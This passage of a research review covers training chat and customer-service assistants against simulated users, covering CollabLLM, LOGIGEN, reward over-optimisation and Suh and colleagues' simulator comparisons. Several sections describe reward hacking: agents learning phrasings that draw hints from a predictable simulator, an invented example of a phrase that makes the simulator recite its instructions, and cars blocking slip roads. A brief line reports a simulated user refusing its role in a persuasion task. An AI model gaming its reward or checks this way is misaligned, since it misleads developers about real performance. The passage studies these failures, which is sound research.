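Wu and colleagues then tested the assistant with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, and made notes about it. They wrote the text with the untrained model, the version instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They rated the conversation after every three exchanges, and rated the text and the whole experience at the end.

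CollabLLM did best, with an average rating of 8.50 out of 10 for its texts. 57% of its users rated theirs "very good", compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. The paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which appears to be the difference between these two percentages. About 64% found CollabLLM highly engaging, against 43% for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's kept rising.

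CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of the version instructed to ask questions. This is perhaps the most persuasive result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If CollabLLM had learned only to prolong conversations with pleasant questions, its users would probably have taken longer.

The differences look smaller against the better of the two other assistants. Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* reports them as 0.12 points for the text, 0.14 points for the interaction and 129 seconds of the user's time. A good instruction to ask questions, without any training, may therefore provide much of the improvement in ratings, but not the time saving.

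Participants' comments on the three assistants are consistent with this. One said the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A user of the version with instructions complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". CollabLLM's questions made one person think of things they had never thought of, but another had to repeat information. The reward may have contributed to this repetition. The judge was given the earlier conversation but instructed to evaluate only the new part, so it may have scored a repeated question as a good one.

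The trial has a weakness as a test of whether the results transfer to people, because its rules made participants behave rather like the simulated user. Wu and colleagues asked them not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. They also required at least eight exchanges. Participants who wanted a quick draft without discussion could not act on that wish, yet they are the users whom too many questions would annoy most. Participants also judged their own texts, so the trial does not show whether other readers would have agreed.

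Even with these instructions, the simulator differed from real people, who wrote shorter, more fragmented messages with less attention to grammar, showed more emotion and changed direction unexpectedly. Suh and colleagues criticise role-played simulators for being too cooperative and tidy, and a later trial with 283 people found no clear benefit from training on one. CollabLLM's trial is still good evidence that its users wrote faster and were happier doing so, at least under conditions that encouraged discussion. The results on clear questions suggest that the same training also made the model too ready to ask questions when there was nothing to discuss.

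### Later rewards that make questions cost something

Several later projects still score whole conversations but treat questions more strictly. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), for example, leaves out engagement. It rewards task performance and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages the user sees. Asking a question therefore raises the reward only if it improves the result enough to outweigh the added penalty.

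Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, also reward progress on the task. They built eight environments in which a language model plays the user, including travel planning, guessing games and customer service. In most of them, fixed rules determine how much progress the assistant has made. One version of the reward discounts later progress:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the progress made at turn *j*, *T* the number of turns and γ a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.8, progress worth 1 point would count for 0.8 at the second turn but only 0.33 at the sixth, so an idle question reduces the reward for any progress that comes after it. Assistants trained with one simulated user, Qwen3-32B, also did well with another, GPT-4o. In some tests they did even better with real people, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the helpful guidance those people gave. But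 fixed rules do not cover everything. One environment rewards the assistant for changing the simulated user's opinion, so success there still depends on the simulator being as hard to persuade as a person.

CollabLLM's reward lets a lively conversation compensate for a failed task. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) prevents this by giving a bonus for good questions only when the final answer is correct. A model could still ask unnecessary questions before answering correctly, so the size of the bonus also depends on the quality of the interaction.

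*CollabSciReM* (2026) compares two models for scientific conversations that differ only in their reward. One was trained with a CollabLLM-style reward and the other with a reward designed around scientific quality. On a set of 20 two-turn questions in science and maths, the model with the scientific-quality reward had the highest accuracy in its model family and the shortest replies, 28% shorter than the untrained model's. This kind of training therefore does not have to make conversations longer or more interactive.

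Tests have also become stricter. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalises models for unnecessary questions and finds that some with respectable success rates, such as Llama 4 Scout, score poorly under this penalty. In an evaluation by Scale Labs, the simulated user provides missing information only if the assistant's question directly targets a known gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The evaluation includes only tasks that models almost never solve without asking but can usually solve with all the information. An assistant cannot do well by asking about everything, as it might with CollabLLM's more cooperative simulator.

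In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of the effect of penalising questions. They trained an assistant to find the parts of a program that need changing to fix a bug, and to do research online. A language model first removed details from each request, while the simulated user kept the full version. The reward combined success at the task, respect for the user's preferences (such as a wish for few questions) and a penalty for the effort each question demanded.

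A question was low-effort if the full request contained the answer, medium-effort if the simulated user could only say "I don't know", and high-effort if a user would have to do further work, such as inspecting the code. The assistant gained 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort, and lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The training formula then limited the total to between 0 and 1, so an assistant that had failed the task completely lost nothing more by asking further bad questions. This gap is similar to the one above CollabLLM's token cap.

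Sun and colleagues also trained a version without the effort penalty. During training, it asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, leaving the user work that it could have done itself. On the programming task, the share of conversations that demanded only low effort fell from 44% before training to 38%. With the penalty, that share rose to 76%. The version with the penalty also had a higher task score, 56.3 against 53.4.

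The assistant also learned to tell unclear requests from clear ones. After training, it asked questions on 100% of unclear programming requests, up from 50%, but the share stayed low for precise requests. Unlike CollabLLM's simulated users, those in this experiment began with a complete request in one of every thirteen training examples, which gave the assistant practice with cases where asking was pointless. Training still slightly reduced the assistant's success at full bug fixes from precise requests, from 56% to about 53%.

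Sun and colleagues then tested the assistant, which had trained with GPT-5-Nano as the simulated user, with four other OpenAI models in that role. Its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, and the share of low-effort conversations ranged from 75% to 89%. This is a fairly weak test of whether the results hold across simulators, since all five models come from one company.

In a trial, 33 people with programming experience worked with the trained assistant, its untrained version or GPT-5 on real bugs. They rated the trained assistant 3.75 overall on average, the untrained version 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79, although GPT-5 solved more of the problems. The trained assistant asked questions in 98% of conversations, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. Some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, or that it kept returning to the same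 point when they could not supply a detail.

The participants also reported more high-effort questions from the trained assistant than from the other two, even though these had remained very rare in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. A simulated user has the full request in its input and can give any detail immediately, whereas a person may have to look for it in the bug report.

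## LOGIGEN: an agent that learned its simulator's habits

CollabLLM's composite score depended heavily on an LLM judge's opinion of each conversation. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by rewarding customer-service agents only for what a program can check. These agents can act on a company's records as well as talk. In one experiment, an agent still got better with the simulated user it trained on while getting worse with another. Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking".

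The LOGIGEN method generated about 20,000 practice tasks in areas such as travel, retail and banking. Each task has a written company policy, a database, and a copy of the database as it should look at the end. The agent reads and changes the database through software tools, and rules built into the database reject changes that break the policy. The simulated user gets a description of a customer and what they want, with instructions to reveal only what the current step requires and never to make up missing details.

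The agent succeeds if the final database matches the target copy, apart from technical details such as timestamps. Training can also deduct points for steps that break the policy or move the database further from the target, and a program calculates these deductions from the database too. The reward does not depend on how friendly or interactive the conversation was.

### A predictable customer and a varied one

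Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the simulated user's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next word *i* a score $z_i$, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the first to 99.9%. A simulated user at this temperature gives nearly the same response every time a conversation reaches the same point.

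The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both times, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The researchers then tested both agents at various stages of training on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The customer in these tests was either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

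| Measure | Trained with simulator at 0.1 | Trained with simulator at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High throughout | No decline |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Rises, then falls | Stable or improving, and higher in the end |

In the retail tests with GPT-4.1, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have seen no sign of the drop and might well have chosen the agent that did worse with GPT-4.1.

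GPT-4.1 being a harder customer doesn't fully explain the decline, because GPT-4.1 played the customer both before and after the peak. The agent trained with the more varied simulator also faced GPT-4.1 and showed no similar decline. The evidence is limited, since Zeng and colleagues describe only one comparison, with no repeated runs. They interpret the decline as a loss of "true task competence", but GPT-4.1 is another simulated user, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

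The result also affects how to read LOGIGEN's main finding, that training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-Bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The main model trained with the simulator at 1.0, the safer of the two settings, so the improvement may well hold with other customers. But the paper compares its 79.5% with GPT-5's 80.0%, and the scores are harder to compare because GPT-4.1 played GPT-5's customer.

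### How the agent can exploit an objective reward

The program that checks whether the database matches the target is always correct. But the agent needs information from the simulated user to reach the target, and the reward does not depend on how the agent gets it. The simulator's behaviour is therefore the most likely cause of any gap between the score and the user's interest.

One of LOGIGEN's tasks illustrates how an agent's wording can affect what the simulated user tells it. The customer is a company director who needs a backup flight and hotel for a business trip. The simulated user is instructed not to mention the hotel until the agent summarises the existing bookings and offers further help. An agent that ends every reply with such a summary and offer will therefore hear about the hotel, but a real director who had forgotten the hotel might decline the offer.

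Zeng and colleagues suggest that their agent similarly learned which phrasings would draw extra hints or favourable responses from DeepSeek-V3.2. A predictable simulator makes such tricks more rewarding. A trick that requires the simulator to give its most likely response three times in a row works only 22% of the time if each response has a probability of 60%, but almost every time if each has a probability of 99.9%.

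This mechanism is inferred from the curves, as the paper gives no examples of such phrasings. The agent may instead have met so little variety in training that it gradually lost its ability to deal with other ways of talking, without ever extracting a hint. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by counting how many details the simulated user volunteers at each stage of training. If the agent was learning to extract hints, the number should rise with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1.

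### The over-optimisation curve

The rise and fall with GPT-4.1 resembles a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices, then optimised a language model against each one. The smaller model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score represented the true value.

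They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the answers away from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as its square root, the gold score *R* followed these formulas:

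$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α determines the early gains and β how fast they wear off, and both constants differ between the two methods. The true value peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Past this peak, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The 2024 follow-up *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

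Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, true quality still rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model favours length, and optimisation then lengthens answers beyond the point where it helps.

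Simulated users may likewise fail in the unusual conversations that heavy training produces. A developer can stop training at the peak without knowing the formula's constants. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. But in Zeng and colleagues' work, a developer could tell when to stop only from the tests with GPT-4.1, not from those with DeepSeek-V3.2.

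More recent work asks how high the peak can be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable true gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation no longer helps unless there is more data. Collecting it is a slow way to improve, since under this simplified formula, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score closely followed the square root of log *M*. The result concerns reward models, but it suggests that a simulated user, too, can support only as much training as its information about people allows. Running more conversations with the same simulator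 adds none.

### A correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that explains why a bad proxy can look good before a system is optimised for it. They start from a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

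One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

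The same idea applies to a customer-service agent in this small example with invented numbers, modelled on one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) in which optimisation favours a rare kind of output. At first, the agent asks careful questions in 49% of conversations, guesses in another 49%, and in the remaining 2% happens to use a phrase that makes the simulated user recite its instructions. Careful questions succeed 70% of the time and guesses 40%, whoever the customer is. The phrase succeeds 95% of the time with the training simulator, but only 30% with other customers.

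In each round of training, the share of each approach grows or shrinks in proportion to its success with the training simulator:

| Round | Careful questions | Guesses | Phrase | Success with training simulator | Success with other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 56% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 9% | 11% | 70% | 63% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 82% | 51% |
| 20 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 94% | 32% |

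Before training, success with the simulator correlates at 0.83 with success with other customers, because the phrase is rare. Training first replaces guesses with careful questions, which is a real improvement. Once the guesses are nearly gone, most of the remaining gain comes from the phrase, and success with other customers falls.

By round 10 it is below its starting level, so Laidlaw and colleagues would call this reward hacking. Over-optimisation begins earlier, just after the peak in round 4. Zeng and colleagues report a sharp fall from the peak but do not say their agent became worse than the untrained model. LOGIGEN therefore clearly shows over-optimisation, but not necessarily reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter sense.

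Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the correlation under the base policy, and the gains are in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, and it grows very large when a rare behaviour becomes common. In the example, χ² is 0.95 in round 4, and the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 6.7 percentage points with other customers. The actual improvement is 8.5 points. By round 20, χ² has reached 44, and the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most about 24 points. The actual loss is 22.

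Developers can therefore reduce the danger by adding a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of the model's choices at each step, but Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the system reaches each situation. In one of their simulations, a program that gave a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. In a long conversation, small changes of wording could likewise add up to exchanges that the original agent would rarely have had. LOGIGEN's main training set the usual penalty to zero, but the paper does not test whether a penalty would have prevented the decline.

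### What variety fixes and what it leaves

An agent gains less from exploiting a simulator's habits when the simulator's responses vary more. Suppose that in the example a higher temperature makes the simulated user recite its instructions less reliably, so that the phrase succeeds only 60% of the time in training. Careful questions now do better than the phrase, and after 20 rounds the agent uses them almost exclusively. Its success rate falls from 94% to 70% with the training simulator but rises from 32% to 70% with other customers. In LOGIGEN's results, too, the agent with the lower training reward did better with GPT-4.1.

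However, changing the temperature only varies the output within what one model is already likely to write. A simulated customer may phrase its answers in many ways but remain patient and cooperative throughout. Zeng and colleagues describe temperature as a first step and suggest using several models as customers, along with varied personalities, interruptions and harder tasks.

Other researchers have built some of these differences into their simulators. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds customers who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages. Strong agents did much worse with them, even though the customers still provided all the information needed. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains small agents with customers who leave out information, and compares fixed levels of omission with schedules that mix the levels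 or raise them gradually.

Using several models may add less variety than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of that evidence and finds that changing the instructions reliably makes a model's answers more diverse. Detailed instructions for different kinds of customer may therefore be worth trying before adding more models, although more diverse text is not necessarily closer to what real customers write.

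Varying the simulated users also cannot remove an error they all share. *DIAL* (2025), a study of how to make simulators more realistic, suggests that less realistic ones tend to comply too readily, which inflates success rates. If every simulator in a mixture does this, an agent can still learn to rely on it. In the task with the forgotten hotel, any simulated user that follows its instructions will mention the hotel at the same cue, whatever its model or temperature. Correcting shared errors requires evidence about real people, which trained simulators use.

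## One training recipe, several simulated users, 283 real people

Suh and colleagues tested whether assistants learn more from a trained simulator than from role-played ones. They trained several assistants the same way, changing only the simulated user, and tested each one with the simulators used to train the others. Then they asked 283 people to choose between the untrained assistant and two of the trained ones.

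### Four simulated users and one assistant

The four simulated users all run on Qwen2.5-14B but differ in where their messages come from. The real messages come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

| Simulated user | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | A model instructed to act as a person | The same model |
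| Role-play with real openings | A real WildChat user | A model instructed to act as a person |
| Role-play with personalities | A real WildChat user | The same, with a personality picked at random |
| WildChat simulator | A real WildChat user | A model trained on what WildChat users wrote |

The instructions for plain role-play come almost unchanged from CollabLLM. The personalities include an impatient user who may answer a question with "just guess", one who wanders off topic and one who types carelessly. Training compares several runs of the same task, so Suh and colleagues gave all the runs in a group the same personality. Otherwise, a run might have scored low only because its simulated user was impatient.

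The WildChat simulator follows a recipe from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025). The model learns to predict a person's next message, or that the person has left, from the conversation so far and a summary of what the person wanted. Suh and colleagues trained it on about 269,000 conversations.

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its reward is the average of two LLM judges' helpfulness scores, which reflect how well the assistant met the user's aim, how useful it was and how clear it was. Unlike CollabLLM's composite score, the reward has no separate parts for efficiency or engagement, so there is no weighting between them to get wrong. Each assistant went through roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges.

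### A 20-point gain that people did not notice

When plain role-play simulated the users in both training and testing, the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit remains possible.

The assistant trained on the WildChat simulator did better, winning 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained on plain role-play (53.4% to 61.1%).

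Suh and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing on a topic chosen from a list. At every turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants over at least five turns, giving at least 450 choices per pair.

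The participants' explanations suggest that plain role-play did change the assistant, but not in a way most people preferred. They liked its complete drafts and tidy structure but often found its writing stiff, with too many bullet points. The untrained assistant was brief and direct, which suited people who wanted a short post. Participants described the assistant from the WildChat simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, although some thought it too long or too literary.

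### What the other simulators revealed

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulated user, on tasks they had kept out of training. They added a second WildChat simulator that no assistant had trained with. It learned from conversations in a different period, when people mostly talked to the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Each column below is an assistant, named after the simulated user it trained with.

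| Tested with | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real openings | Personalities | WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

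Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. In the top row, all four trained assistants are within 1.1 points of each other. A developer with only the plain role-play simulator would have seen a 20-point improvement and had no good reason to train differently. Testing with the same simulated user as in training therefore hid the failure.

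The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator leads the one trained with plain role-play by only 0.2 points in the top row of the table, but by 4.6 and 5.0 points with the other role-played users and by 9.6 and 9.8 with the two WildChat simulators. The 4.6-point gap is notable because that tester differs from plain role-play only in its first message. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator, however, does at least as well with role-played users as the assistants that trained on them.

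Schatzmann and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in flight booking in 2005, and their systems were simple enough to show which habit was responsible. The strategy trained on the crude bigram model often mentioned a detail, such as the destination, and waited for the caller to confirm it without asking a question. The bigram model usually responded. The more sophisticated Pietquin model often stayed silent when the detail was correct, as a person might, so the system used up many turns waiting.

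A recent experiment with customer-service agents shows how misleading it can be to test an agent with the same simulated customer it trained with. In *Not Every User Says It All*, one small agent trained with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the tasks, the agent trained with the smaller customer was 3.9 points ahead when tested with that customer, while the other agent was 8.8 points ahead when tested with the larger one. A developer who tested with only one customer would therefore have favoured the agent trained with it. The figures are rough, since they come from single training runs tested on 34 tasks.

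Qian and colleagues had the same problem. Their assistants did better after training with GPT-4o as the simulated user than with Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests. They attribute the advantage at least partly to this match. Without tests that also use Qwen3-32B as the user, the effect of the match is hard to separate from GPT-4o's quality as a training partner.

### What a cross-simulator test still misses

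With the WildChat simulator, the assistant from plain role-play scored 72.9, against 60.9 for the untrained one. A developer who ran this test would have learned that a better assistant existed, but would also have concluded that plain role-play had improved the assistant by 12 points. The trial with real people did not confirm that improvement. One likely reason is that the two judges used in training also scored every conversation in the table, so anything they rate more highly than people do raises the scores in every row. The trial also covered only writing, while the table covers everything WildChat users asked for.

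Simulated users can also share an error. All three strategies that Schatzmann and colleagues trained opened by asking for all four flight details at once. On average, they requested more than 90% of the missing details at each point, while the handcrafted systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers faced with so many questions would probably have been misunderstood more often, or hung up. None of the three user models represented callers' reluctance to answer many questions at once, so testing each strategy with the other models could not reveal the shared error.

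A simulator trained on people may, however, exaggerate a difference. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used a cooperative cooking game to compare agents trained with copies of themselves and agents trained with a model of human play. The agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse when paired with the human model. They also did worse with real players, but the gap was smaller.

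When Phan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the simulated user in a persuasion task, it refused to play its part. The resulting scores of zero did not reflect the agents' performance.

Cheaper checks of the simulator alone cannot yet safely replace trials with people. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work. They tried four existing sets of quality measures, and none caught more than six of the ten.

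### Real requests, larger simulators and no simulator at all

Suh and colleagues also ran a test without a simulated user, using WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held back from WildChat. The assistant writes only the last reply. Three judges not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 points written for that conversation, such as whether it acknowledges a complaint the user made. The assistant that satisfies more points wins the comparison.

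| Training partner | Model behind it | Points satisfied | Wins against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personalities | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personalities | Qwen3-14B | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personalities | Qwen3-32B | 59.2% | 63.3% |
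| WildChat simulator | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| WildChat simulator | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| WildChat simulator | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | – | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The results put the assistants in the same order as the trial did. The two trained assistants that people talked to differ in both the simulator and the openings used in training, because the WildChat simulator starts from real openings and plain role-play does not. On WildBench, real openings alone add 3.0 percentage points, and replacing the role-played later messages with the WildChat simulator's adds another 4.9. Some of the advantage that people noticed may therefore come from the openings, which a developer can copy from old conversations without training a simulator. The trial did not include the two assistants that would settle this, one trained on role-play with real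 openings and the other on role-play with personalities.

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended requests. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with plain role-play, and in editing it satisfied 10.2 points more. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or programming, so a trial with only programming tasks might well have missed the simulator's effect.

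WildBench probably favours the WildChat simulator somewhat, since WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The Prolific participants' preference is better evidence because they were not drawn from that source.

Using a larger model to role-play the user did not clearly produce a better assistant. The assistant trained with the Qwen3-32B version won 52.3% of its comparisons with the one trained with the original, which is within the range of chance. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without making them more like a real user's. Naous and colleagues go further and report that better assistants make worse simulators, though here the larger simulators did not produce worse assistants.

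Size did help the WildChat simulator. The assistant trained with its 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons. The larger simulator also predicted what real users wrote slightly better. On average, it was as uncertain about the next word or piece of a word as if choosing among 4.01 equally likely options, compared with 4.22 for the 14-billion version and 4.85 for the smallest. A larger model can learn more from human data, but role-play doesn't provide any.

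The last row of the table shows an assistant trained on single turns, without a simulated user. In training, it reads a real conversation up to some point and writes the next reply, and the same judges score only that reply. This assistant beat all three trained with the role-played Qwen2.5 simulators, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of the comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter WildChat simulator.

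WildBench suits this method because its format exactly matches the training. With the five simulated users, the assistant from the WildChat simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points. So simulation can add something to real conversations, but apparently only when the simulated user is good enough. Otherwise, a developer who has the conversations may do better by training on them directly.

### Longer conversations

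Suh and colleagues also compared conversations of different lengths, using the assistants trained with the WildChat simulator and with role-play from real openings. In tests with the role-played user, the difference between the two assistants' scores stayed about the same at every length. In tests with the WildChat simulator, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the one trained with role-play fell faster.

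Role-played users send clear, cooperative follow-ups, so a fifth turn is hardly more difficult than a second. An assistant trained only with them gets little practice with users who are ambiguous or withhold information, and each turn it handles poorly makes the next one harder. Another possible explanation is that the longer conversations may involve harder requests, since the averages at each length come from different conversations. This is less likely to apply to the trial with people, where everyone stayed for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator also tended to win more often as the conversation went on in that trial, although the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

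### Why CollabLLM's users noticed an improvement

Wu and colleagues also trained CollabLLM on a role-played user, with nearly the same instructions, yet their 201 participants rated it higher and finished sooner. Suh and colleagues modelled their trial on CollabLLM's, so the kinds of writing were the same, but several other things differed.

The difference in rewards is a plausible reason. CollabLLM's reward encouraged questions, while the helpfulness reward in Suh and colleagues' experiment gave no separate credit for them. A model without CollabLLM's training, but with instructions to ask questions, received ratings close to CollabLLM's. An assistant can learn to ask questions from a fairly unrealistic simulated user, as long as that user has something to reveal.

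Look-ahead explains less of the difference. CollabLLM rewards each reply and Suh and colleagues score only whole conversations, but both methods take later turns into account. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator had no per-reply rewards either, and it still improved with real people. CollabLLM also started from a larger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the WildChat assistant's 3-billion-parameter model could evidently improve too.

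How the assistants were trained may matter more than their size. CollabLLM was first trained on GPT-4o's replies. On the document task, this step alone accounted for about nine tenths of the gain in BLEU and nearly four fifths of the gain in interactivity, before the assistant had tried its own replies on the simulated user. Good examples from a stronger model can help people even if the simulator that helped to select them is unrealistic. The assistants in Suh and colleagues' experiment learned only from their own attempts, and had many thousands of conversations in which to find out which replies scored well with their simulator.

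The two trials also measured different things. Each CollabLLM participant rated a single assistant. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with others on earlier chatbots and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing whole conversations better detected differences that build up over several turns, and rating one model at a time worked well when the models were similar but differed slightly in quality.

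Having people choose between assistants at each turn may disadvantage one that asks questions. Wu and colleagues had made a similar argument about comparing single replies in training. Suh and colleagues' trial also could not measure time saved, because both assistants shared one conversation. Ratings are imperfect too, because people use a ten-point scale differently and CollabLLM's participants had no second assistant to compare with.

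The two findings are compatible. CollabLLM's trial tested the reward, examples and simulator together against an untrained model, so it cannot show how much the simulated user contributed. Suh and colleagues varied only the simulated user and found that plain role-play contributed little or nothing that people noticed. Running CollabLLM's method with the WildChat simulator, and timing the participants, would show whether the method could do even better.

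### How far the results reach

Suh and colleagues repeated the WildBench comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found the same order, with wins against the untrained model rising from 54.9% for plain role-play to 67.0% for the WildChat simulator. This is reassuring, because they trained only one assistant of each size per simulator. But both sizes are small, so the results don't show what would happen with a much more capable assistant, which might need less help from training or might find a simulator's weaknesses faster.

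All the simulated users in the main comparison share one base model, everything is in English, and the trial with people measured only their preferences.

The WildChat simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it may make more errors as further training makes the assistant less like those models. It already tended to repeat the previous message, which Suh and colleagues corrected by making it try again at a higher temperature.

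They suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, so errors have less time to accumulate. But, like CollabLLM's short look-ahead window, this leaves later consequences out of the reward. Another option is to collect new conversations with the improved assistant and retrain the simulator on them, which brings back some of the expense of involving people.

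Developers also can't simply use the WildChat simulator for other kinds of test. A simulated customer in a booking or refund task has to follow pages of instructions about its goals and what it can do, but the WildChat simulator was trained to work from a short summary. People also talk differently when they need a refund than when they want help with a story. For customer service, developers still mostly rely on role-play.

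## A customer-service benchmark repeated with real customers

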